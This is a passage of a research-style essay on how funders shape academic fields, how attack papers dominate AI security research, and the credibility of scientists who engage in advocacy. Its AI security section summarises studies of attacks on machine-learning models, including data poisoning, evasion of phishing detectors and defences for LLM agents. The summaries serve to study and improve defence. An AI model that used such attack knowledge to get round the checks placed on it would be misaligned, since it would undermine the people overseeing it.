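After the Morris worm, DARPA placed CERT at an institute it already funded, but university research on security had no such funder outside defence. In October 2001, William Wulf, the president of the National Academy of Engineering, told a congressional committee that no agency had ever believed it was responsible for funding basic research on computer and network security, according to Route Fifty's *More money is needed for cybersecurity, researchers say* (2001). The Air Force, ARPA and the NSA had paid for much security research, but only to meet their own needs.

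### How a grant becomes a career

A call for proposals offers money for work on a particular subject. A professor who wins a grant typically spends much of it on doctoral students, who take about five years to train and then look for jobs, often in the same subject. Universities create those jobs more readily if they expect the people they hire to win grants too. A centre can pay for things that a single project can't, such as a library, visiting fellows or a journal. All of this depends on people expecting more money later, because a student who starts a five-year doctorate on a three-year grant is relying on someone to renew it.

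Bioethics grew in roughly this way. The Rockefeller Foundation helped pay for the Hastings Center, which started the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, whose staff built a research library and edited an encyclopedia. In 1972 and 1973 the foundation also funded teaching programmes at Harvard and the University of Wisconsin. Muehlhauser, who was working for a funder when he wrote about the field, quotes two scholars who were not, the sociologist Renée Fox and the historian Judith Swazey. They thought bioethics would very probably have been "stillborn" without money from foundations and federal agencies.

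### Civilian money for security

Carl Landwehr, who had surveyed the formal models of military security, joined the National Science Foundation (NSF) a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to run a new programme called Trusted Computing. *Looking Backwards (and Forwards)* (Landwehr, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) includes his account of the programme. The NSF had funded some cryptography before, but this was its first direct move into the rest of computer security. Researchers sent in about 140 proposals, and Landwehr could fund about 37 of them from a budget of just under $5 million. Judging by the number of proposals, many researchers already wanted to do this work but lacked a civilian agency to fund it.

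In November 2002 Congress passed the Cyber Security Research and Development Act, which authorised about $900 million over five years, mostly for the NSF. The Act covered research grants, university centres and doctoral training, including support for students who intended to become professors. But an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately. Trusted Computing grew into a broader programme, Cyber Trust, with a budget that Landwehr puts at $25 million or more. The NSF also paid for scholarships and some other security work outside that programme, but the total was well short of what the Act allowed.

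Demand grew faster than the budget. In *Cyber Security: A Crisis of Prioritization* (2005), the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee reported that Cyber Trust had funded 8 per cent of proposals in 2004, compared with about a quarter in Landwehr's first round. The committee estimated that American universities had fewer than 250 active cyber security specialists. By 2022 the successor programme had more than 1,000 active awards, worth nearly $400 million in total. That total covers several years, so it can't be compared with the earlier annual budgets, but it is enough to support careers in the field.

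The new sponsor also had a different idea of security. In *The Future of Cybersecurity*, Landwehr (2004) said Cyber Trust aimed for computer systems that people could depend on for needed services even during an attack. That aim covers denial of service, which researchers with military sponsors had been slow to study. Civilian money also supported work on everyday machines. In 2006 Tadayoshi Kohno and Kevin Fu began testing an implantable heart defibrillator with a wireless connection, and found that an unauthorised person could change its settings or make it deliver a large shock. Kohno told the NSF programme's anniversary meeting in 2022 that he knew of no malicious attack on such a device. He credited research like his with making medical devices and millions of cars safer, though he was speaking to a sympathetic audience at an event hosted by the funder.

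Another speaker at the meeting, the cryptographer Gene Tsudik, was less complimentary, saying that many of his colleagues had written lots of articles about certain kinds of wireless network that, like unicorns, "no one has ever seen". A civilian sponsor had widened the subject, but some of the researchers it attracted still turned to problems that were easy to publish on.

### A share of the genome budget

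In 1988 James Watson, who was about to lead the Human Genome Project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced that the project would fund studies of the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics. The NIH and the Department of Energy at first set aside about 3 per cent of their genome budgets for this work. The NIH later raised its share to 5 per cent, and Congress made that a legal minimum in 1993. The whole project was expected to cost about $3 billion, so these percentages would come to between $90 million and $150 million, far more than bioethicists had ever received for a single subject.

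A fixed percentage was better than an ordinary grant for building careers, because it rose with the main budget and nobody had to argue for it again each year. The NIH kept the programme after the project ended in 2003 and soon began paying for university centres as well.

The arrangement gave ethicists money to study problems such as genetic discrimination, but little power. A task force linked to the programme recommended in 1993 that health insurers should not use genetic information, but Congress did not pass a law on it until 2008. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who resigned as chair of the programme's working group, wrote in her 1999 memoir *The Clone Age* that Watson had told a meeting he wanted a group that would talk and never get anything done. He may have been joking, and Andrews had fallen out with the programme's managers. The money was also limited to genetics, so an ethicist who thought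 that poor patients' access to ordinary medicine mattered more had no comparable fund to apply to.

### Nuclear policy and its few funders

Foundations paid for much of the independent study of nuclear weapons policy, which governments had reasons to keep to themselves. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, was president of the Ford Foundation from 1966 to 1979. Under him, the foundation helped establish arms control programmes at several universities, including Harvard and Stanford. The biochemist Paul Doty founded the Harvard programme in 1973, and its staff launched the journal *International Security* in 1976. In 1978 another Ford Foundation grant helped turn the programme into a permanent research centre. In 1991 researchers there published a study of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union broke up. One of them,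 the future secretary of defense Ash Carter, briefed the senators who were drafting a programme to secure those weapons.

The MacArthur Foundation joined in 1985 with a commitment of $25 million over three years. Part of it paid for fellowships that required young scholars to learn something outside their own discipline, so a physicist might study politics. From 2014 to 2020 MacArthur gave more than $100 million for nuclear policy. In July 2021, after MacArthur decided to leave the field, Politico reported that the foundation had been supplying close to half of the field's private funding. MacArthur had aimed to end the production of material for nuclear weapons but concluded that it could see no path to that goal. It offered about $30 million in final grants to help organisations adjust by the end of 2023.

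Seven months after the announcement, Russia invaded Ukraine and its president hinted at using nuclear weapons. The foundation had based its decision on the prospects of its own strategy, which had little to do with the size of the danger. But because the field had so few other funders, one board's judgement about its strategy caused a crisis for the whole field. AI safety is vulnerable in the same way because most of its money comes from one circle of donors.

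Governments too can withdraw funding suddenly. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) reports that the NSF had cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants by January 2026.

### Companies and the study of fairness

In March 2019 Amazon and the NSF announced that each would provide up to $10 million over three years for university research on fairness in AI. The NSF reviewed the proposals, and Amazon had no part in choosing the winners. Some researchers were suspicious of the timing. Two months earlier, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini had published an audit showing that Amazon's face-analysis software made many more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and Amazon had publicly disputed it.

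Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, objected to the arrangement in a *Nature* article that May, *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*. He argued that the NSF was lending Amazon the legitimacy of its review process in return for about 0.03 per cent of the company's research and development spending the year before. He thought this weakened public research as a counterweight to company-funded research. Leaving the choice of projects to the NSF addresses the worry that Amazon would pick its friends, but Amazon still helped to decide which subject got a programme. A programme on making AI fairer is unlikely to fund much research into whether a company should sell face recognition to the police at all.

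Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) searched the public records of computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for ties to 14 large technology companies. Among academics whose funding they could trace, 58 per cent of those working on AI had received company money, as had 58 per cent of those working on AI ethics. When the Abdallas included past jobs, internships and similar links, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers had a financial tie of some kind. Their paper, *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compares this with the tobacco industry's funding of scientists, which the industry used to look responsible and to find academics who would be useful to it.

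These figures show how common the ties are but provide little evidence about whether the ties changed anyone's research. With 32 of 33 people connected to a company, there is almost nobody without such ties to compare them with. The equal shares also suggest that companies weren't singling out ethicists.

Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, drew on medicine and public health, where companies have long paid for evaluations of their own products, to argue that FAccT needed stronger protection against conflicts of interest. The medical evidence is better than anything available for fairness. Lundh and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, found that studies of drugs and devices reported favourable results about 27 per cent more often when the manufacturer sponsored them. Reviewers can make this comparison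 because many medical trials test similar treatments in similar ways, whereas fairness papers differ too much to be compared like this.

Companies' control over their employees is easier to see. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or take her name off it. Gebru, who had earlier written a study of face-analysis software with Buolamwini, said Google had fired her. Google said it had accepted her resignation. FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship in March 2021.

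### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

Funding might draw researchers to a subject, or it might go to people who wanted to work on it anyway. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how strongly NIH funding affects what biomedical researchers choose to work on. The NIH lets scientists propose almost any subject but also runs one-off competitions on subjects it has chosen.

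He compared the text of each call with what scientists had published before, and then looked at who applied. In simplified form, his model of a scientist's decision is

Pr(apply) = *α* + *σS* + *φP* + *δn*

where *S* is the similarity between the call and the scientist's earlier work, *P* is the money on offer and *n* is the number of rivals the scientist expects. Myers had to include rivals because a large prize attracts more of them, which puts some people off. Without *n* in the equation, scientists would seem to care less about money than they do. The ratio of the two main effects gives a price. If the NIH moves a call further from a scientist's work, so that similarity falls by Δ*S*, it has to add

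Δ*P* = (*σ*/*φ*) × Δ*S*

to keep that scientist equally likely to apply, for the same number of rivals.

Getting scientists to change direction turned out to be expensive. Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, gives an elasticity of about 0.1, so 10 per cent more expected money buys a change of about 1 per cent in similarity. According to the abstract of his 2018 working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. He calls that distance "qualitatively small". The American Council on Science and Health gives the example of a researcher who switches from a vaccine for one virus to one for another, using the same laboratory animals and approach. The published abstract omits the dollar figure and states only that a small change requires a substantial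 amount of funding.

Biomedical laboratories have specialised equipment and staff, so these numbers are probably higher than the cost of moving a fairness researcher, who may need little more than a new dataset. Myers also warns that his results apply to the scale on which the NIH was using such calls. His method covers scientists who have already published, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of attracting a student who has not yet chosen a subject, which is probably much lower. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) stresses that the high costs arise once a scientist's career has begun, which is a strong argument for funding doctoral posts in a new field.

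Other studies disagree about whether winning a grant changes what people research at all. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) followed applicants to 21 targeted calls from a Swedish foundation between 2011 and 2018. Applicants' later papers moved towards the subject of the call more than those of similar scientists who had not applied, but the winners moved no further than the losers. Writing a proposal may give people ideas and collaborators that they keep even if they lose. The applicants may also have been moving that way already, and Mancuso and Broström acknowledge in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (2026) that they have not fully separated the two explanations.

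Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026) found in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* that American scientists who won energy grants moved towards the subject of the grant more than a matched group did. The shift was largest for ARPA-E, an agency that deliberately recruits newcomers to clean energy, and smaller for the NSF's general calls. This is encouraging for funders, but if the matched scientists had never wanted to change subject, some of the difference reflects the winners' existing wish to do so.

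It's also unclear how long a change lasts. Mancuso and Broström report that the winners Myers studied drifted back towards their old work after a few years, but Myers wrote in a 2024 summary that the change in direction persisted. Both could be right if the winners only partly returned to their old work.

Scientists can take up a new subject quickly without waiting for a grant. *How has COVID-19 shaped scientists and the future of science* reports that 67 per cent of the scientists who wrote the 89,000 papers on COVID-19 published in 2020 had done no relevant research before. Those papers were less likely than others to cite a funding source, and grants tended to support scientists who changed direction only slightly. But *The pivot penalty in research* (2025) found that the further researchers moved from their earlier subjects, the less successful they were at publishing the results, including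 during the pandemic.

### Do funders narrow the problem?

If established scientists are this expensive to redirect, funders probably shape a field more by choosing whose students get paid than by changing people's minds. Everyone in the field can then be sincere while the field still leans towards its sponsors' interests. The Pentagon's preference for secrecy is the clearest example. Neumann and colleagues add that the priorities of the NSA's evaluation centre may have removed incentives to invest in harder alternatives.

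The usual defence of sponsors who narrow a field is that the field would not have existed without them. This is convincing for computer security in the 1970s and fairly convincing for bioethics. It is weaker for algorithmic fairness, because the workshop began in 2014, five years before the programme with Amazon, although universities and company laboratories paid the attendees' salaries. Even where the defence is true, it justifies having a funder but not that funder's view of the problem. Some sponsors have widened a field. MacArthur made its fellows study a second discipline, and the NSF's security programmes eventually drew on half a dozen of its research directorates, well beyond computer science.

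A funder can also narrow research by threatening to stop paying. In early 2025 the press published lists of words, such as "diversity" and "climate crisis", that American agencies were using to screen grants. Rohner and colleagues compared economists' working papers from before and after the lists appeared. At universities that relied more on federal money, the share of papers using the listed words to discuss gender, race or the environment fell by about 2.5 percentage points relative to other American universities. About half of the fall came from papers whose main question concerned one of those subjects, so research topics were changing as well as wording. The fall was similar among papers that acknowledged no federal funding, which suggests that economists were censoring themselves even in work the government had not paid for. The estimate is less certain for individual economists. When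 Rohner and colleagues classified each author only by their own university, without counting their co-authors' universities, the effect was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

A researcher who can turn to another funder has less reason to censor herself. Gebru opened her own institute in December 2021, a year after leaving Google, to study AI's harms without company control. She began with $3.7 million, and her backers included the Ford Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation, which was then winding down its nuclear grants.

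## Attack papers and the gap between security research and practice

Even with a grant, an academic researcher has to publish to keep her job. In computer security she can write an attack paper, which mainly shows how to break a system, or a defence paper, which mainly offers a way to prevent, detect or limit attacks. Critics inside the field complain that attack papers are easier to publish and that academics therefore write too many of them. If they are right, the field may have drifted from the aim of its founders, who studied break-ins only in order to protect information.

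### Why an attack is easier to publish

An attack paper has to show only that one method breaks one version of a system, often under conditions that help the attacker. A defence paper claims that every possible attack will fail, including attacks by people who have studied the defence and are looking for a way round it. Nobody can list every possible attack, so researchers can test a defence only against the ones they can think of.

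Suppose a defence has a 95 per cent chance of withstanding each new attack, and these chances are independent. The chance that it withstands 20 attacks in a row is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Even this good defence will probably fail within 20 attempts, and reviewers who have seen earlier defences fail have reason to distrust the next one. An attack paper stays accurate longer, because it is still a correct record of the flaw after the manufacturer has fixed it.

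*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) lists other advantages that attacks have in AI security research. Researchers can try a known attack on each new model and report a new result. A defence has to work across many models and datasets without making the system slower or less accurate, and a method that protects against one danger sometimes increases another. A university laboratory can demonstrate some attacks on computer chips with equipment that anyone can buy, but preventing them may require the manufacturer to redesign the chip. AI safety researchers may face similar incentives, since it is easier to show that a model misbehaved once than to show that it never will.

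### The case for publishing attacks

Basin and Capkun (2012), in *The research value of publishing attacks*, argued that security research improves when people more effectively share what they learn from attacks. They thought an attack was worth publishing if, for example, it gave a broad new insight.

Simha Sethumadhavan and Adrian Tang of Columbia University describe such a case in Computer Architecture Today, a blog about computer hardware design. In the early 2010s, researchers showed that someone could take control of a car's brakes through its internet connection. The programming error they used was familiar, but their work also showed that manufacturers had neglected the basic design principle of keeping a car's core controls separate from the parts that go online. Newer cars have better security partly because of that research.

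An attack can also persuade companies to adopt a defence that already exists. In 2012 a paper proposed a way to stop computer processors from leaking some information. In 2015 Sethumadhavan and Tang's group showed that attackers could exploit such leaks through a browser, and several major web browsers then adopted this defence. This fits Kingdon's account of policy, in which a remedy may go unused for years until something draws attention to the problem.

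Sethumadhavan and Tang wrote partly because hardware researchers seemed to look down on this work. More than one respected colleague had asked them something like, "They found a bug? Is this really computer science/engineering?!"

Security researchers have doubts as well. At a panel in 2016, one speaker compared the field to medicine and said that publishing attacks does little to "help make the patient better". Herley and van Oorschot reported the remark in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), where they distinguish papers about individual programming errors from papers that reveal a new class of attack. Individual errors seldom force designers to rethink their defences, but a new class of attack may do so by showing that a widely trusted precaution doesn't work.

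*Attack papers are case studies*, a post on the blog Bentham's Gaze, suggests reading attack papers the way scientists in other fields read detailed reports of a single occurrence. A case study can establish that something is possible, but it is much less useful for finding out how common it is. Astronomy and the theory of evolution both began with observations of this kind. On this view, reviewers should expect an attack paper to have a clear method and to explain which existing theory the case supports or challenges, but not to contain the statistics of an experiment. One more case study won't help a company much in deciding what to fix first, because that usually requires knowing what attackers do most often.

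### Security's claim to be a science

Herley and van Oorschot's view of attack papers is part of a broader criticism of security research. Several governments had promoted and funded research under the name "Science of Security" for about ten years, but Herley and van Oorschot saw no evidence that it followed scientific principles any better than other security research. Some insiders had been harsher. In 2001 Roger Schell, who had championed the security kernel three decades earlier, described the field as full of "pseudo-science and flying pigs".

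The philosopher Karl Popper held that a claim is scientific only if some possible observation could prove it wrong. A break-in proves that a system is insecure, but no observation can prove that it is secure, because an attacker may succeed tomorrow. The claim that a password must contain digits and special characters to be secure therefore cannot be refuted, since that would require finding a password without them and knowing it was secure. A researcher could instead define a secure password as one that withstands 10¹⁴ guesses. She could then prove things about passwords, but she could not prove whether real attackers stop at that many guesses.

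As a result, experts can always argue for another precaution but can hardly ever show that an old one is unnecessary, so users face more and more rules. In the late 1970s, experts recommended digits and special characters because they assumed people would then choose passwords that looked random. Hardly anyone tested this assumption for three decades, and when researchers did, they found it was wrong.

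Mathematical proofs have caused similar confusion. Researchers broke a version of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, after others had proved it secure. The proof relied on a model that left out something real programs do.

By this standard, an attack is good evidence when it breaks something people believed was secure. Herley and van Oorschot complain that attack papers too often don't identify the belief being tested. Such a paper suggests that somebody should add a defence, but it doesn't establish who needs one or whether it would be worth the cost.

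Some researchers reply that security can't work like other sciences because its opponents think and adapt. Herley and van Oorschot point out that biologists study pathogens that evolve, and that unscientific fields often claim to be unique. But they chose their examples to illustrate errors, not to review the whole literature. Like a good attack paper, their article shows that the errors happen, sometimes in influential work, but not how common they are.

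### Two counts that seem to disagree

Two studies from 2026 appear to contradict each other about whether attacks dominate. Zhang classified by hand the works cited in 16 survey papers on AI security and privacy. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attacks per defence. The ratio was 2.10 in security venues and 1.12 in AI venues. Defence papers were slightly more common than attack papers at NeurIPS and ICML, but the main computer vision conferences had about 5 to 17 attack papers for each defence paper.

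In *Who Shares What?* (2026), Walter, Sauerwein and Woods used GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI language model, to classify 9,728 abstracts from ten security conferences held between 2014 and 2022. Four of the conferences were academic, four served the security industry and two served cyber insurers. Defensive talks outnumbered offensive ones at every conference except DEF CON, a hacker conference where 64 per cent of the talks were offensive and 15 per cent defensive.

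Zhang found about 2 to 3.5 attack papers for each defence paper at the same four academic conferences, so the choice of venues can't explain the disagreement. Most of it arises because Walter and colleagues included every kind of security, from passwords to networks, whereas Zhang looked only at AI.

A third count supports this. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the same four conferences from 2019 to 2021, and 72 per cent of them were about attacks. The conferences together averaged about 450 papers a year during the period Walter and colleagues studied, so AI security probably made up only about 6 per cent of their programmes. Even a strong preference for attacks among so few papers would hardly change the overall share of attack papers.

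| Count | What it covers | Who labelled the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 1,162 works on AI security that 16 surveys cite | A person, from titles, context and some abstracts | 1.24 attacks per defence |
| Apruzzese and colleagues | 88 papers on AI security at four academic conferences, 2019–2021 | The researchers | About 2.6 attacks per defence |
| Walter and colleagues | 9,728 abstracts on all kinds of security at ten conferences, 2014–2022 | GPT-3.5 | More defences, except at DEF CON |

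The difference in period matters less. Zhang's surveys cite work up to 2025, and the gap between attacks and defences opened around 2016 and was widest in 2021. But the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues examined all fall within the period Walter and colleagues covered, and they still lean towards attacks.

Labelling probably accounts for some of the rest. Zhang judged each paper's main contribution and left out papers in which neither attack nor defence was dominant. Tools that help people hide from face recognition counted as attacks, although their users might well call them defences. Walter and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to label each abstract as offensive, defensive or neutral, and its labels matched human ones for 92 per cent of a sample of 264 abstracts. Even so, both people and software might label an abstract defensive if it reports a flaw and ends with a remedy.

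Zhang's overall ratio also depends heavily on the choice of surveys. One survey, about a single type of attack, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, about defences with mathematical guarantees, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Including duplicates, the 16 surveys together cite 1.40 attack papers per defence paper. Removing the survey about attacks lowers the ratio to 1.10, and removing the one about guaranteed defences instead raises it to 1.92. The higher ratio in security venues is more credible, because Apruzzese and colleagues found something similar without relying on surveys.

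Walter and colleagues also found little exchange between academics and industry. Only 5 per cent of academic authors spoke at an industry or insurance conference, and only 7 per cent of industry security speakers appeared at an academic or insurance one. These figures leave out academics who attended industry conferences without speaking, but they suggest that many researchers had few chances to test their ideas on people who deal with attackers every day.

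### What attackers do and what companies use

Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom worked for technology companies, describe how Facebook stops spam. Academics often assume an attacker who sends a message to a single program, sees whether it gets through and tries again. Facebook has four layers of defence, which look for automation, suspicious accounts, unusual behaviour and, finally, forbidden content. A spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked him. The last layer, which contains the kind of model that academics usually attack, deals mostly with real users who post forbidden material. This is close to the abuse that Stamos accused the field of neglecting.

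They also studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that trick people into giving away passwords. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers reviewed about half of them and picked out 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to confuse it. The tricks were simple and took little effort, and the attackers probably needed none of the calculations found in academic attack papers. But the study would have missed any more sophisticated attacks that fooled the detector completely, because the detector would not have marked those pages as uncertain.

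Researchers often judge how much effort an attack takes by counting queries, the attacker's tries against the system, but a contest to evade phishing detectors showed that this count can be misleading. Four teams got all ten test pages past all seven detectors. The winners, two specialists, used 320 queries and finished on the last day of the 42-day contest. A lone contestant who used 608 queries had finished a month earlier. The fourth team used 9,982 queries but had probably automated most of its attempts.

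Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, on why such attacks were not his priority. He argued that cybercrime is a business, and that the main expense for criminals would be building a tool that could produce many different attacks. Simpler methods were already getting past detectors. He said this in 2022, and AI systems that write code have probably made such tools cheaper to build since.

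In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Between April and July 2023 they asked what outsiders could see or change in the respondents' systems, then compared the answers with the assumptions in papers on six types of attack. Each type was possible against some of the systems, but the papers often assumed more access than the systems allowed. Many assumed that an outsider could both inspect the model and send it inputs, but only about 4 per cent of respondents allowed this. About 35 per cent let outsiders send inputs without seeing the model.

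Some of the mismatches are less serious than they look. Of 16 papers on tampering with training data, 13 assumed that the attacker could change between 10 and 30 per cent of it. Fewer than 11 per cent of respondents took that share of their data from public sources, which outsiders might reach. But up to 30 per cent of respondents took more than that, and an attack that needs 10 per cent could work against them too. No single attacker is likely to control all of a company's public sources, though, so these figures are an upper limit on the danger. Grosse and colleagues found their respondents through personal contacts, social media and online groups. Their figures for the six attacks count only what outsiders could reach, so they leave out the danger from a dishonest employee or client.

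Newer surveys add little. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed only 12 professionals, some recruited through a 2023 conference. Respondents with a security background worried more about attacks on AI, while a machine learning background made no clear difference. With so few people and several comparisons, these results could easily be due to chance.

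Wang, Li and Tian's *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) has better evidence about AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files and browsing the web. It compares 59 academic papers with 21 agents in use in April 2026. Sixteen of the agents let users limit what the agent could reach, 15 asked for approval before certain actions and 14 let users write rules for it. None of the 21 used either of two defences that academics had proposed: labelling data by how far the agent should trust it, and having a language model check each action against the user's original request.

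Wang and colleagues claim that academics study these two unused defences most. Their table lists 8 and 5 papers on them, but 13 on rules for agents, which two thirds of the products use. The gap exists, but it is narrower than they suggest. They think companies have learned from experience that people judge an agent's actions more reliably than another model does. Companies may also like approval requests because they are cheap and leave the responsibility with the user. Wang and colleagues accept that the requests work badly, because one programming task can produce dozens of them and people stop reading. More defence papers alone would not solve this problem, since companies are not using some of the defences academics have already published.

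### Innocent explanations

A surplus of attack papers would matter less if companies had good defences that they kept secret. Academics gain from publishing attacks, but companies that describe their protections may help attackers and competitors. Facebook's layered defences support this explanation, because most papers on evading spam filters had assumed a single classifier. Some of the defences missing from the products Wang and colleagues studied may also exist, since outsiders can't easily detect hidden checks. Zhang replies that secret defences add nothing to shared knowledge. Hospitals can't copy them, and independent researchers can't test whether they work. Companies may not have neglected defence, but the public literature still contains too little of it.

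A young field may also need to learn how systems fail before it can protect them. Zhang accepts this for new areas but points out that the gap widened as AI security matured, when it should have narrowed. AI systems changed quickly during those years, so researchers may have had to start again with each new kind. That explanation is weak for image classifiers, because researchers have been attacking them for more than a decade and the computer vision conferences still lean furthest towards attacks.

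None of the counts shows that reviewers prefer attacks. Testing that would require comparing the attack and defence papers submitted to conferences with those accepted. Security conferences may publish more attacks partly because the people who develop defences for AI are often machine-learning researchers, who send their work to NeurIPS or ICML. Fairness researchers seem to divide their papers between venues similarly.

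Secrecy and youth don't explain what researchers chose to test. Of Apruzzese and colleagues' 88 papers, 63 per cent included experiments on images and only 5 per cent on malware, phishing or network intrusions, which security companies fight every day. Researchers can download public image collections in minutes, much as fairness researchers could download the COMPAS data. This choice of what to test is better evidence of problem drift than the number of attack papers. Experiments on images could still teach general lessons, as experiments on fruit flies have in genetics, but someone has to check those lessons on the systems people use. Only a fifth of the 88 papers included experiments on a real system.

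## Does public advocacy cost scientists their credibility

Unlike security researchers, who argue about which findings to publish, climate scientists argue more about what to say in public afterwards. The American climatologist Stephen Schneider gave the best-known account of this difficulty. In the hot summer of 1988, when James Hansen told the Senate that warming had begun, reporters and politicians kept asking Schneider whether the greenhouse effect had caused that year's drought.

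### Schneider's double bind

Schneider (1988), in *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, wrote that scientists face a "double ethical bind". Loyalty to the scientific method means stating every doubt, but most scientists also want to prevent harm, and for that they need publicity. A twenty-second television report could reach 50 million Americans but left no time for a single qualification. Schneider was glad that people had finally noticed the greenhouse effect, but he feared that if the next summer was cold and wet, the public would lose interest and scientists would lose some of their credibility.

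His own answer was to look for metaphors that conveyed both the danger and the uncertainty. He compared a summer's weather to a roll of nature's dice, with perhaps 120 faces. Greenhouse gases replace some of the cold faces with warm ones. One hot summer can't show whether the dice are loaded, but waiting for more rolls is risky because the gases keep building up.

In a 1989 interview with the magazine *Discover*, Schneider said that each scientist must find the right balance "between being effective and being honest", and added, "I hope that means being both." In 1996 the economist Julian Simon, writing in a newsletter for American physicists, falsely quoted him as saying that scientists should consider "stretching the truth". Simon told the editor about the mistake, but his replacement quotation still left out the hope of being both. Schneider complained in his reply that critics almost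 always dropped that sentence. He recommended that scientists back their short statements with articles and books that contain the caveats. He also wanted them to tell audiences that "what can happen" is a scientific question, while "what to do" is a choice about values.

Scientists can also feel pressure to understate risks. RealClimate describes a "reverse double ethical bind", in which scientists who think fear discourages people may feel they should play down the worst cases to keep the public hopeful.

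### The case for restraint and the case for speaking

Ulf Büntgen, a geography professor at Cambridge, argued for restraint in a 2024 journal comment. *Distinguishing science from activism* (Ludemann, 2024) quotes its opening passage, in which he wrote that scholars "should not have a priori interests in the outcome of their studies". He was equally worried about activists who pretend to be scientists. According to Varsity, Cambridge's student newspaper, he thought confusing the two roles could damage the credibility of the whole field.

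A little probability theory shows why perceived neutrality might matter. Someone who can't check a scientist's calculations has to judge how much her warning depends on the evidence. By Bayes' rule,

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × Pr(warning if there is danger) / Pr(warning if there is none)

An advocate may be honest and still lose influence, because the effect of her warning depends on what listeners believe about her. Suppose a listener thinks a danger is as likely to be real as not, and that a neutral scientist would warn of it 90 per cent of the time if it were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. The scientist's warning multiplies the odds by nine, so he should now be 90 per cent sure the danger is real. If he thinks an advocate would give the warning 45 per cent of the time when the danger was not real, her warning only doubles the odds, and he should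 be 67 per cent sure.

A scientist who says nothing, however, has no influence on the outcome. Schneider told colleagues who avoided reporters that they were leaving others to explain the science, and that those people might do it badly. The historian Naomi Oreskes writes in Scientific American that scientists who publicly backed a ban on the chemicals destroying the ozone layer helped win support for the treaty that phased those chemicals out.

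Büntgen's critics also reject his picture of neutrality. Van Eck, Messling and Hayhoe (2024), in *Challenging the neutrality myth in climate science and activism*, argue that activism does not inherently bias research and that value-free science is neither possible nor desirable. *The activism responsibility of climate scientists and the value of science-based activism* (2025) objects that he never defined "science" or "activism". The critics have a point, since a researcher who became an activist because her results alarmed her had no prior stake in those results, but it is harder to be sure that she will treat her next result as impartially.

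In *Advocacy* (2025), a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, the reasons for holding back were the risk of biased science and the abuse of authority. The reasons for speaking out were a duty to warn the public and a duty to defend science. Some interviewees held more than one of these views. Experiments on credibility can't show whether advocacy biases research, because an audience could trust a biased scientist or distrust a careful one.

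### What people say they want

Most people say in surveys that they want scientists to take part in public life. In 2021 Viktoria Cologna, Oreskes and their colleagues published a survey of about 900 people in Germany and the United States. Most respondents in both countries wanted climate scientists to be more politically engaged than they already were. Oreskes reports majorities on this subject of 70 per cent in Germany and 74 per cent in the United States. Most of the climate scientists in the study also supported advocacy for policies.

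The largest survey, *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025), covered 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Trust in scientists averaged 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. People rated scientists' competence higher than their honesty or openness to other views. In most countries, most people thought scientists should be more involved in society and policymaking.

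But only a slim majority supports advocacy by scientists. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) puts support at 54 per cent in the 68-country survey, with 20 per cent opposed. It also cites an American survey in which 51 per cent wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates, including 67 per cent of Democrats and 35 per cent of Republicans.

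Survey answers also depend on the question. *An anchor in troubled times* compares German surveys from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. In September 2019, with climate protests in the news, 56 per cent agreed that political decisions should be based on science. In April 2020, when the question was about the virus, 81 per cent agreed. The share who agreed that it is not up to scientists to get involved in politics also rose. The two views are compatible if people want scientists to inform political decisions but not to act as politicians.

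Many scientists already do more than give advice. *Climate change engagement of scientists* (2024), led by the psychologist Fabian Dablander, surveyed 9,220 researchers in 115 countries. Wyatt, Gardner and Thierry (2024) report in *Actions speak louder than words* that 29 per cent of respondents had taken part in climate advocacy, 23 per cent in legal protests and 10 per cent in civil disobedience. These shares are probably higher than among scientists in general. Dablander's team emailed more than 250,000 academics, fewer than 4 per cent replied, and those already involved had more reason to answer.

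### One scientist's post and one journal's endorsement

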